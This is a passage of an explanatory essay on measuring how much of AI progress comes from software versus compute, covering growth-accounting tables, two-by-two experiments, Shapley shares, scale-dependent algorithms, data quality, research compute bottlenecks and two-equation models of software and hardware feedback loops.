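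Shares can also legitimately exceed 100 per cent or be negative. In Hulten's figures for the United States, the residual supplied 162 per cent of the growth in output per person in the 1860s, because the inputs alone would have reduced output per person. The same would happen in AI if software progress slowed from threefold to 2.5-fold while compute growth rose from fourfold to sixfold. Compute would then supply 182 per cent of the acceleration and software minus 82 per cent.

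The best-known exercise of this kind is *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000). US labour productivity grew faster in the late 1990s than in the first half of the decade, and the paper estimates how much of the increase came from information technology (IT). The first three columns below are in percentage points a year.

| Source of growth | 1991–95 | 1996–99 | Change | Share of the speed-up |
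|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of IT equipment and software | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 43% |
| Other capital | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 3% |
| Skills of the workforce | 0.44 | 0.31 | −0.13 | −13% |
| Efficiency in making computers and their chips | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 25% |
| Rest of the residual | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 39% |
| Labour productivity | 1.53 | 2.57 | 1.04 | 100% |

The rows don't add up exactly because of rounding. The use of computers and more efficient computer production together accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration. The unexplained part of the residual contributed more than the improvements in computer production.

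The table separates buying more computers from getting better at making them, which is close to the distinction between a larger stock of chips and better chip technology. It doesn't show why businesses bought so many more computers, though falling prices were an obvious reason. Oliner and Sichel concede that their method finds only the immediate sources of growth and call the result a "superficial explanation". Similarly, a table that attributed 30 per cent of an AI acceleration to compute wouldn't show whether investors, AI revenue or AI-designed chips had caused compute to grow faster.

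The measured size of an acceleration can depend on what the accounting includes. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, confirmed that IT was central to the late-1990s productivity revival. But counting investment in intangibles such as know-how and organisation also changed the measured size of that revival.

### The two-by-two test

All of this arithmetic assumes that a software improvement is worth the same factor whatever hardware it runs on. To check, an experimenter can fill in four cells, as in the low-precision example, by running the old and the new software on both the old and the new hardware. "New hardware" here means all the compute available this year, whether the increase came from better chips or from more of them. Suppose the results, in units of last year's performance, are:

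| | Old hardware | New hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1 | 4 |
| New software | 1.5 | 12 |

The new software alone gives a factor of 1.5, and the new hardware alone gives a factor of 4. These multiply to 6, but the two together give a factor of 12, so the interaction contributes a further factor of 2.

Software's share now depends on the order in which the analyst introduces the changes, because the second change is credited with the interaction as well as its own effect. If the software comes first, it raises performance from 1 to 1.5 and gets 16 per cent of the total. The hardware then raises performance from 1.5 to 12 and gets 84 per cent. If the hardware comes first, it raises performance from 1 to 4 and gets 56 per cent. The software then raises performance from 4 to 12 and gets 44 per cent.

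The residual method always puts software second. An analyst who knew only that performance had grown twelvefold and compute fourfold would attribute the remaining factor of 3 to software, as in the simple case above. The whole rise from 1.5 to 3 would look like better algorithms, though none of that extra gain was available on the old hardware. An interaction can also be smaller than 1. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested several software improvements whose separate gains implied a combined gain of 21.7-fold, but together they gave 7.9-fold.

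Researchers have carried out the full test in other fields. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, applied it to programs that decide whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a long logical formula. They took three programs written between 1996 and 2003 and three from between 2016 and 2019, and ran both groups on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The cells show how many problems at least one program in the group solved:

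| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old programs | 87 | 124 |
| New programs | 124 | 198 |

New software alone solved 37 more problems, and so did new hardware alone. Together they solved 111 more, so 37 of those gains required both. That joint part may be too low, because the newest combination solved 198 of the 200 problems and could not have scored much higher.

Most comparisons fill in less of the table. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes tests of successive releases of commercial optimisation software on fixed hardware. The software's speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. Because these tests cover only one column of the table, we can't tell from them whether the newer releases would have gained less on an older machine.

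*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much hardware and algorithms each sped up these solvers. Hardware became about 20 times faster. Algorithms improved about ninefold for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and about 50-fold for the harder version in which some quantities must be whole numbers. On a logarithmic scale, software therefore accounts for 42 per cent of the speed-up in linear programming and 57 per cent in the harder version. The paper's total speed-ups, about 180-fold and 1,000-fold, are the products of the hardware and algorithm gains, so they include no separate term for the interaction between the two.

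### Sharing out the joint gain

The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging over all the orders. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 for dividing winnings among players who cooperate. In the invented example there are only two orders. Software contributes a factor of 1.5 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, while hardware contributes 4 or 8:

software's credit = ½ × (ln 1.5 + ln 3) = 0.752

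hardware's credit = ½ × (ln 4 + ln 8) = 1.733

The credits add up to 2.485, the natural logarithm of 12. Software gets 30 per cent and hardware 70 per cent. Each gets credit for what it achieved alone plus half of the interaction. In the satisfiability experiment, software and hardware get 50 per cent each, because their separate gains were equal. If we instead add up the problems that each of the three programs solved, software's share is 56 per cent.

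*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) uses the Shapley value to explain progress on ImageNet, a test of identifying what is in a photograph. It averages the contributions of algorithms, compute and the amount of training data over the six orders in which the three can be improved. Algorithms received between 25 and 70 per cent of the credit, depending on the two programs being compared, and compute between 30 and 55 per cent. Algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones.

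Shapley shares add up to the whole gain and don't depend on choosing a particular order. Factors that contribute equally in every order get equal credit, and a factor that never adds anything gets none. Erdil and Besiroglu note that no other rule meets certain combinations of such requirements. This makes the Shapley value a fair way to share credit, but it doesn't identify causes. If the new software had designed the new chips, the whole twelvefold gain would trace back to software, but the calculation would still give hardware 70 per cent.

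The shares also do not predict how much of the gain would be lost if one of the improvements were missing. Without the new hardware, performance would be 1.5 instead of 12, a loss of 84 per cent of the gain on the logarithmic scale. Without the new software, it would be 4, a loss of 44 per cent. The losses add up to 128 per cent because removing either improvement also removes the interaction. A government considering limits on chips would underestimate their effect if it used the Shapley share of 70 per cent instead of the 84 per cent figure.

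The Shapley shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides the factors. Suppose the new software consists of a new model design and new low-level code, and the interaction appears only when both run on the new hardware. If the analyst lists the design and the code separately, each of the three factors gets a third of the interaction. Software's total share then rises from 30 to 35 per cent, even though the hardware and software are the same as before.

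The shares also depend on the scale. In plain units, performance in the example rose by 11, from 1 to 12. Software added 0.5 when it came first and 8 when it came second, an average of 4.25, or 39 per cent of the total gain. The joint part is 68 per cent of the total in plain units, compared with 28 per cent on a logarithmic scale. Even when software and hardware simply multiply, with no interaction on a logarithmic scale, the joint gain in plain units is large.

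The effect of the scale on the shares varies. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated their calculation using log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of correct to incorrect answers, and the shares barely changed. For language models, Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95 per cent of the fall in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to compute. That is generally more than the 58 per cent share calculated from the growth of effective compute, though the two calculations also compare different models and periods. Ho and colleagues also count larger training datasets as part of compute, because processing more data takes more operations, while Erdil and Besiroglu give data a separate share.

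An analyst can avoid splitting the interaction by reporting it separately. In the invented example, software alone accounts for 16 per cent of the gain, hardware alone for 56 per cent, and the interaction for the remaining 28. The advantage is clearest when an acceleration comes entirely from the interaction. Suppose that in each of two successive years, new software alone would multiply performance by 1.5 and new hardware alone would multiply it by 4. In the first year there is no interaction, so performance grows sixfold. In the second year the interaction doubles the combined gain, so performance grows twelvefold.

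Neither improvement sped up, and a separate joint item would account for the whole acceleration. The Shapley value would split the credit equally between software and hardware. Compute grew fourfold in both years, so the residual method would show software progress rising from 1.5-fold to threefold and would credit software with the entire acceleration. An outsider using that method might announce a software explosion when the change was in how well the software and hardware worked together.

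The number of separate joint items grows quickly as factors are added. Two factors have one interaction, but five have 26, and a full test of them needs 32 combinations. A table with 26 joint items is hard to read, so the Shapley value is a reasonable summary when a single set of shares is unavoidable. With only software and hardware, it is better to publish all four cells, because readers can calculate the Shapley shares from the cells but can't recover the cells from the shares. Publishing the cells is also better when feedback loops would take off only together, since an equal split could suggest that each loop alone would produce half of an explosion.

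### Running the test on leading AI models

A frontier developer already has two of the four cells, last year's leading model and this year's. The other two require new training runs. If training compute has grown fivefold, training with the new software on last year's compute uses a fifth as much compute as this year's leading model did, and training with the old software on this year's compute uses the same amount as that model. The test therefore adds about 120 per cent to the compute bill for training this year's model, and most of the money goes on a model that the developer expects to be worse than the one it already has. The chips would also be unavailable for research or customers during the runs.

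A fair run of the old software is hard to define. Training settings that worked last year may fail with five times the compute. If engineers adjust them using what they have learned since, the "old" software includes some new knowledge, and the test underestimates software progress. But without adjustment, the old software may do badly just because the settings don't suit the larger run, and the test then overestimates software progress. Small-scale tests need much less compute, but those in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used models with at most 29 million parameters, far smaller than leading models.

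New software may not run on old hardware, for lack of memory or of instructions that the old chip doesn't support. When choosing their old computer, Fichte and colleagues ruled out machines with a Pentium II processor, which could use only 512 megabytes of memory, because modern operating systems and solvers need more. Their "old hardware" was therefore the oldest they could get to run modern software. Selecting machines this way will tend to exclude the cases where new software depends most on new hardware.

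Old software can fail on new machines too. Fichte and colleagues found that the source code of one old program had apparently been lost and that another would not run on any fairly recent version of Linux. In slides on the optimisation study, Koch points out that faster clocks and memory speed up even old, unmodified programs, but that a program must at least be recompiled to use a new chip's added instructions. An experimenter who doesn't recompile the old software will underestimate how much the new hardware can speed it up and credit the difference to the new software.

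If the new software won't run on the old hardware, the realistic entry for that combination is 1, meaning no gain, rather than zero, because a developer with only old hardware would keep using the old software. With that entry in the invented example, software's share is zero if it is added first and 44 per cent if it is added second, and its Shapley share is 22 per cent. Even this may give software too little credit, because without the new chips the engineers would have spent the year writing better software for the old ones.

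The satisfiability experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the 2019 computer (195), but only 77 on the 1999 computer, where a program from 2016 solved 106. Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware was partly responsible. Testing only MapleSat19 would have made software seem much more dependent on hardware than it was.

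When the missing training runs are too expensive, researchers can estimate their results statistically. Erdil and Besiroglu, like Ho and colleagues, fitted an equation to published results from many models, then used it to predict how well old algorithms would have done with more compute and new algorithms with less. These predictions are least reliable where an old algorithm would need enormous amounts of compute to match a new one. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the compute needed for 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months. For 88 per cent accuracy, the same equation gives a halving time of 0.67 months, or about three weeks.

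Measuring progress in optimisation software involves a similar difficulty. If an old program can't solve a problem within the time limit, we can't calculate a speed-up. The comparison by Koch and colleagues has to leave such problems out of its average, which understates software progress because the biggest advance in the new programs is that they solve problems the old ones couldn't.

For language models, better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together, and Ho and colleagues warn that this makes the two contributions hard to separate. Few published results pair old algorithms with huge amounts of compute, or new algorithms with very little. The 22,000-fold gain comes from extrapolating the fitted trend over nine years, and Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

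## Correcting for software gains that depend on computing power

The 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency rests on the assumption that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one. If the saving grows with the size of the run, some of the progress credited to software would not have happened without more chips. Researchers also need compute earlier, for the experiments they use to find and test new algorithms.

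### Improvements that pay off at scale

Ho and colleagues built this assumption into the equation they fitted to about 231 language models, in which each year makes every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and every piece of training text worth a fixed percentage more, whatever the size of the model. They also tried equations in which the benefit of scaling up changed over time. These fitted almost as well, so we can't tell from the data whether the assumption is right. The rate is also uncertain. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, halving every 4.5 months would give a gain of about 17 million-fold, while halving every 14.3 months would give about 190-fold.

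*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues published in 2025 and have since revised, tests the assumption with new training runs. In one set of runs, they took a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one modern component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to predict text equally well. A modern optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.67. A better way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and moving the step that rescales numbers between layers reduced it by a factor of 1.87. Most of the other changes had smaller effects. Together, all the innovations they tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10 at this scale.

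This is the 7.9-fold combined gain mentioned earlier, well short of the 21.7-fold that the separate gains imply. Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with a car analogy. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the surrounding parts don't suit it, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, removing one component from a recipe that engineers have tuned around it exaggerates the component's value. Multiplying the gains reported for individual techniques therefore tends to overstate software progress.

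The other set of runs trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes, to see whether the gap between them changed. The measure was loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, minus the part that no model could remove. For both designs this fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute the Transformer saves:

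saving ∝ compute^(1 − 0.067/0.093) = compute^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9 times at one level of loss and 29 times at a lower one. A Transformer without its post-2017 improvements had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's, so those improvements save roughly the same proportion of compute at every scale.

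A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data also matters more at scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Under this rule, named after Jared Kaplan, a developer with ten times as much compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much training text. The Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind published in 2022, increases both about equally. The rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan tested but diverge in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching rules using published equations instead of measuring it, and assumed that developers had followed each rule in turn.

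They then extrapolated everything to a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, under the Kaplan rule | 352× |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× |
| Changes treated as equally useful at every scale | 2.6× |
| All together | 3,360× |

The top two rows supply 88 per cent of the total software gain on a logarithmic scale, but a smaller share depended on growth in compute, because the Transformer was already better in small runs. By the same reconstruction, the total software gain at 10¹⁶ operations is about 20-fold, which is 37 per cent of the way to 3,360-fold on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gain, about 63 per cent, appeared only because compute grew.

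Compute rose 1.3 million-fold between those two levels. If we multiply the gains, as effective compute does, the residual method attributes 37 per cent of the growth to software and 63 per cent to compute. These match the previous pair of percentages only by coincidence. If we report the interaction separately, as in the two-by-two test, software alone accounts for 14 per cent, compute for 63 per cent, and the interaction for 23 per cent.

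Scale-dependence also helps explain why the measured rate of software progress varies so much with the choice of baseline algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with ever more compute. Its algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, but it is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. The 63 per cent comes from the LSTM falling further behind as compute grows, not from any discovery after the first year.

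### How far to trust the reconstruction

The experiments used very small models and took three days on eight NVIDIA V100 chips. The 2023 training runs were at least ten thousand times larger, and a small error in the exponents grows when extrapolated that far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent in each direction while keeping the measured result at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, which includes the 22,000-fold estimate. Ho and colleagues start in 2014 and the reconstruction starts in 2012, so annual rates are easier to compare than totals. The rate is 2.1-fold in the reconstruction and 2.83-fold in Ho and colleagues' estimate.

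The slope for LSTMs may understate how well they scale. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have published very little on large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues' estimate for the Transformer is only 7.2-fold, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. But their equation allows the advantage to grow very little with scale, from 6.6-fold at 10²² operations to 7.2-fold at 10²⁵. The scaling experiments are better evidence that the advantage grows, although its size at the frontier remains uncertain.

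Other omissions could raise the total or the part that depends on scale. The reconstruction leaves out better training data and better tokenization, and it stops before reasoning models. It also treats the gain from mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which that gain grew with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² operations, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The article also uses an earlier version of the reconstruction, which ran to 2025 and gave a total efficiency gain of 21,400-fold. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain in that version fell to 155-fold, and the doubling time for efficiency lengthened from about 7 months to 13.

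### When better algorithms have to wait for compute

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show what scale-dependence could do to a software feedback loop. The usual assumption is that capability C equals algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute T. Their alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to use them. With invented values of 10 and 40, the model gives these capabilities:

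| | Training compute 10 | Training compute 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms at 10 | 100 | 400 |
| Algorithms at 40 | 100 | 1,600 |

Better algorithms don't increase capability on the old compute. Adding compute alone multiplies capability by 4, and improving both multiplies it by 16. If AI researchers pushed the algorithms to 1,000 while compute stayed at 10, capability would still be 100, so a software loop would stall there however good the researchers were.

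The model also shows how the residual method can show software progress when nobody is doing research. Suppose the algorithms are already at 1,000 and a developer raises compute from 10 to 40. Capability goes from 100 to 1,600. An analyst who divides capability by compute gets 10 before and 40 after, and concludes that software improved fourfold, although the developer only bought chips. Here, 1 per cent more compute raises capability by 2 per cent and 1 per cent better algorithms do not raise it at all, whereas the usual model gives both an elasticity of 1. Estimates of how compute affects capability therefore can't be substituted for estimates of how algorithms affect it. Cunningham and colleagues make this substitution in their calibration and flag it as uncertain.

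They also suggest another explanation for the evidence, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would have little reason to look for an algorithm that needs a thousand times more compute, and no way to check that it worked. It might look instead for better uses of small training runs, as Cunningham and colleagues say academic labs do to some extent today. Economists call it directed technical change when the incentives of the time affect what gets invented.

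If that is right, the 20-fold gain at small scale underestimates what researchers could have achieved had compute stayed flat. The historical record can't confirm this, because compute grew throughout the period. Forethought adds that larger runs may make new kinds of algorithm worth finding, so if a software explosion began with far more compute than today's, there might be more to discover than past progress suggests. Scale-dependence is therefore good evidence that past software gains needed growing compute, but weaker evidence that future gains will.

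### Progress that comes from data

Better training data also raises measured algorithmic efficiency. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish better text from algorithms that learn more from the same text. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data accounts for most of the gain, though he also saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) says that most software progress may come from data quality, and that relaxing some common assumptions could change estimates by close to a factor of ten.

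Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. They chose a published model recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

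The two gains didn't multiply. Improving both together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 gives 44. Patel and Han nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed effect for the recipe to a fixed effect for the data explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores at one compute level. Both findings can be true because benchmark scores and compute savings are different measures. Compute savings are the relevant measure for dividing growth in effective compute between software and hardware, and multiplying the separate savings would overstate the software gain threefold.

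Data counts as software in these accounts, so the finding doesn't by itself shift credit to hardware, but it does complicate the correction for scale. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps large models less than small ones, which have little capacity to waste. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped at low compute but hurt when compute was high enough. If this pattern holds, estimates from small runs would understate the Transformer's value and overstate the value of data selection for frontier models.

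Patel and Han also think their own figure of 3.7 understates the contribution of work on models. Much of that work kept training stable as models grew, or let developers spread a run across many more chips. Such advances may save no compute in a small run, but without them developers could not have used the extra chips they bought. An accounting table would list the resulting growth under compute.

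### Finding algorithms takes experiments

Researchers need compute to find new algorithms as well as to benefit from them. Two inputs to research are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. More researchers could make up for scarce chips by choosing experiments more carefully and running smaller ones. But if every promising idea needs a large test run, extra researchers will have to wait for chips.

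Economists summarise this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. The inputs are substitutes if the value is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how total research effort changes from a starting value of 1 when AI multiplies the number of researchers but compute for experiments stays the same. The figures come from a standard formula that gives the two inputs equal weight.

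| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the researchers | 10,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 (in between) | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 | 2.00 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, adding AI researchers could at most double research effort, no matter how many were added. Sustained software progress would need more compute for experiments even if every algorithm worked equally well at every scale.

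Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contained 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the period, so they measured how much the companies increased compute per employee in response. The increase was large and gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes.

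Whitfill and Wu's alternative calculation gave the opposite answer. As leading models grow, a realistic test of an idea may have to grow too, so progress may depend on how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford. They measured this number as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet staff took a falling share of spending, which suggests that companies couldn't easily replace experiments with people. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

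The data aren't good enough to show which of these answers is right. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments per company constant, and they warn that the estimate built on it "could be badly wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, with 90 per cent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would distort the results if the true ratio changed over time, but not if it stayed constant. The headcounts also mix researchers with other staff, and many of the wages are estimates from job postings and salary websites.

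The calculation that found the inputs to be substitutes uses somewhat better data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should have left its estimate of the elasticity unchanged, and the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero, so an analyst should treat the elasticity as unknown.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) takes a more direct approach and estimates how much compute past discoveries used. It covers 36 pretraining innovations (improvements to the main training run) used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of these still needed thousands of chips for a brief test. For the rest, the number of operations used rose 2.53-fold a year. Compute per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold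 a year, so researchers were also spending more on experiments.

Even so, a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to the capacity of eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the catalogued innovations. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The count includes only experiments in published papers, so it leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. It also gives every innovation equal weight, so losing half of them could remove much more or much less than half of the progress.

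The catalogue and the earlier reconstruction together show why the two kinds of dependence need separate treatment. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, among the fewest for any innovation in the catalogue that required substantial training. The experiments behind the Chinchilla rule used about 2,600 times as many. But the Transformer needed enormous training runs to deliver most of its gain. Researchers might therefore have discovered it even under a cap on experiments, but a cap on training runs would have removed most of its value.

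Experiments on the research process could give better answers than company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, or using AI agents as the staff to reduce the cost. Researchers would also need to retest the teams' algorithms in much larger runs, since success with a small budget doesn't show that an idea works at the frontier. Only a few companies could afford those runs. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling either alone would add little but doubling both would add a lot, the inputs are complements.

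Compute for experiments can account for a large part of software's share of growth. In the earlier example, software improved threefold and compute fourfold, so software supplied 44 per cent of the growth. Cunningham and colleagues weight each research input by its share of spending, and cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If the other two-thirds is spent on compute for experiments, and both researchers' labour and this compute triple every year, compute supplies two-thirds of the growth in research effort, and so 29 of software's 44 percentage points. Compute's total contribution, direct and indirect, then rises from 56 to 85 per cent.

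The spending weights are valid only if companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs. If staff and compute are strong complements, stopping the growth in compute would reduce software gains by more than the weights suggest. An analyst should also keep the 29 points separate from the direct 56, because the 29 relate to how the software was produced.

### Stating a corrected share

A claim about software progress should specify the amount of compute and the baseline algorithm. "Software improved threefold" could mean that this year's methods need a third of the compute to match last year's leading model, or that their advantage over a design nobody has used for years has grown. Last year's best methods are the more useful baseline for judging a recent acceleration.

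Measuring software efficiency against an old baseline can make an acceleration in compute look like an acceleration in software. Suppose compute grows fourfold in one year and eightfold in the next, while developers use the same Transformer throughout. With the exponent of 0.28 from the scaling experiments, the Transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises 1.47-fold in the first year and 1.79-fold in the second. The residual method would therefore attribute 22 per cent of the speed-up to software, whereas it would correctly attribute none if the baseline were the previous year's Transformer.

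The analyst should then estimate the software gain at last year's compute and again at this year's, and report both. Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the scaling evidence, which covers only pretraining, puts software progress at 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. With training compute growing fivefold a year, software's share is 36 per cent at the frontier rate, as calculated earlier, but only 20 per cent at the small-scale rate. The capability index implies a much higher share, but nobody has measured how much of its tenfold yearly gain would have remained if compute had stayed the same.

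## Testing whether either feedback loop would suffice alone

Testing what would have happened without one source of an acceleration requires a model in which software and hardware each speed up research on the other. The analyst can then remove one of these two effects, leave everything else unchanged and see whether progress still accelerates. Knowing each source's share of the acceleration isn't enough to work this out.

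### A model with both loops

Davidson and colleagues treat the economy as a network of research fields that help one another. With only two fields, software and hardware, the model comes down to two equations. S is the level of software and H is hardware quality:

growth rate of S = S^(−βS) × H^(φS)

growth rate of H = H^(−βH) × S^(φH)

Each β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets as a technology improves, after subtracting any help the technology gives to research on itself. Each φ (phi) measures a spillover, or how much one technology speeds up research on the other. Better chips speed up software research because they can run more AI researchers. Better software speeds up chip research because it makes those AI researchers more capable or cheaper to run. The number of human researchers stays fixed.

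Suppose both βs are 0.5 and both φs are 0.6. Doubling software alone cuts software's growth rate by 29 per cent, because the next improvements are harder to find, while doubling hardware raises it by 52 per cent. Once both have doubled, software and hardware each grow about 7 per cent faster than before. If the first doubling took a year, the next would take 93 per cent of a year, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years.

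The general condition comes from asking when each growth rate rises. Software speeds up when the help it gets from hardware outweighs its own drag:

φS × growth of H > βS × growth of S

Hardware speeds up when

φH × growth of S > βH × growth of H

If we multiply the left-hand sides together and the right-hand sides together, the growth terms cancel:

βS × βH < φS × φH

When this condition holds, the two growth rates settle into a ratio at which both keep rising, and the model explodes. The example meets the condition because 0.25 is less than 0.36.

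If AI stops helping with chip research, φH falls to zero. The right-hand side then becomes zero, which is below 0.25, so there is no explosion. Setting φS to zero instead has the same result, so each link is necessary. If a link's credit is the share of the explosion that would disappear without it, each link gets 100 per cent and the total is 200 per cent, for the same reason that the losses in the two-by-two test added up to more than the whole.

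The effect of cutting a feedback loop takes time to appear. If software and hardware both start at a growth rate of 100 per cent a year and AI then stops helping with chips, software's growth rate keeps rising for about four months, by less than 2 per cent, before it starts to fall. A developer that ran this test for only one quarter could wrongly conclude that the hardware link didn't matter.

### What to switch off

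"Without hardware feedback" can mean that chips stop improving, or that they keep improving only as fast as human engineers could manage alone. Most studies of a software explosion assume that chips stop improving. But progress by human engineers alone is the right baseline for deciding how much hardware improvement to credit to AI.

The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose human engineers would improve chips by a steady 40 per cent a year without help from AI. In the example, software growth would then settle at 0.6 ÷ 0.5 × 40 = 48 per cent a year. With frozen chips, it would fade towards zero. Growth does not accelerate indefinitely in either case, so both comparisons lead to the same conclusion about whether an explosion occurs. But an analyst who used frozen chips as the comparison would credit AI chip designers with the 48 per cent annual software growth that human-designed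 chips would have supported anyway.

Chips can also be necessary without being part of any loop. Burtsev models physical compute as a ceiling on the software advances a developer can use. In one hypothetical scenario, going from broadly capable AI to far more capable AI takes a hundred times as much compute, and the available compute grows 25 per cent a year. A developer that begins this stage with eight times the compute it needs never reaches the ceiling, while one that begins with twice what it needs reaches it and slows down. Cutting off new chips would eventually hold both developers back, even if human engineers had designed every chip.

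### How much automation would be enough

The two equations can also show how much research AI would have to take over. Let AI do a share aS of the tasks in software research and a share aH of those in hardware research. The amount of AI labour grows with both S and H, and 1 per cent more of it raises research effort in each field by that field's share of 1 per cent. Automation therefore creates the spillovers and also offsets part of each field's own drag. If the drags before automation are 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware, the condition for an explosion becomes

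(1 − aS) × (0.2 − aH) < aS × aH

which simplifies to

aS + 5 × aH > 1

These are the weights in the calibration by Davidson and colleagues, whose full condition adds terms for the other sectors of the economy. Hardware counts for five times as much because, historically, its research has run into diminishing returns much more slowly. With the other sectors left out:

| Software research automated | Hardware research automated | Sum | Result |
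|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 1.0 | On the threshold |
| None | 20% | 1.0 | On the threshold |
| 17% | 17% | 1.02 | Just explosive |
| 60% | None | 0.6 | Fades |
| None | 10% | 0.5 | Fades |
| 60% | 10% | 1.1 | Explosive |

In the last case, neither loop crosses the threshold alone, but the two together do. Progress would fade without the 10 per cent of chip research that AI does, even though an observer who saw AI doing most of the software research might call the result a software explosion.

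In the top row, even complete automation of software research only just reaches the threshold, so whether a software-only explosion is possible depends on small differences in the estimate of software's returns. A little automation elsewhere also makes a large difference. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, output becomes infinite within six years when software research is fully automated and everything else is 5 per cent automated.

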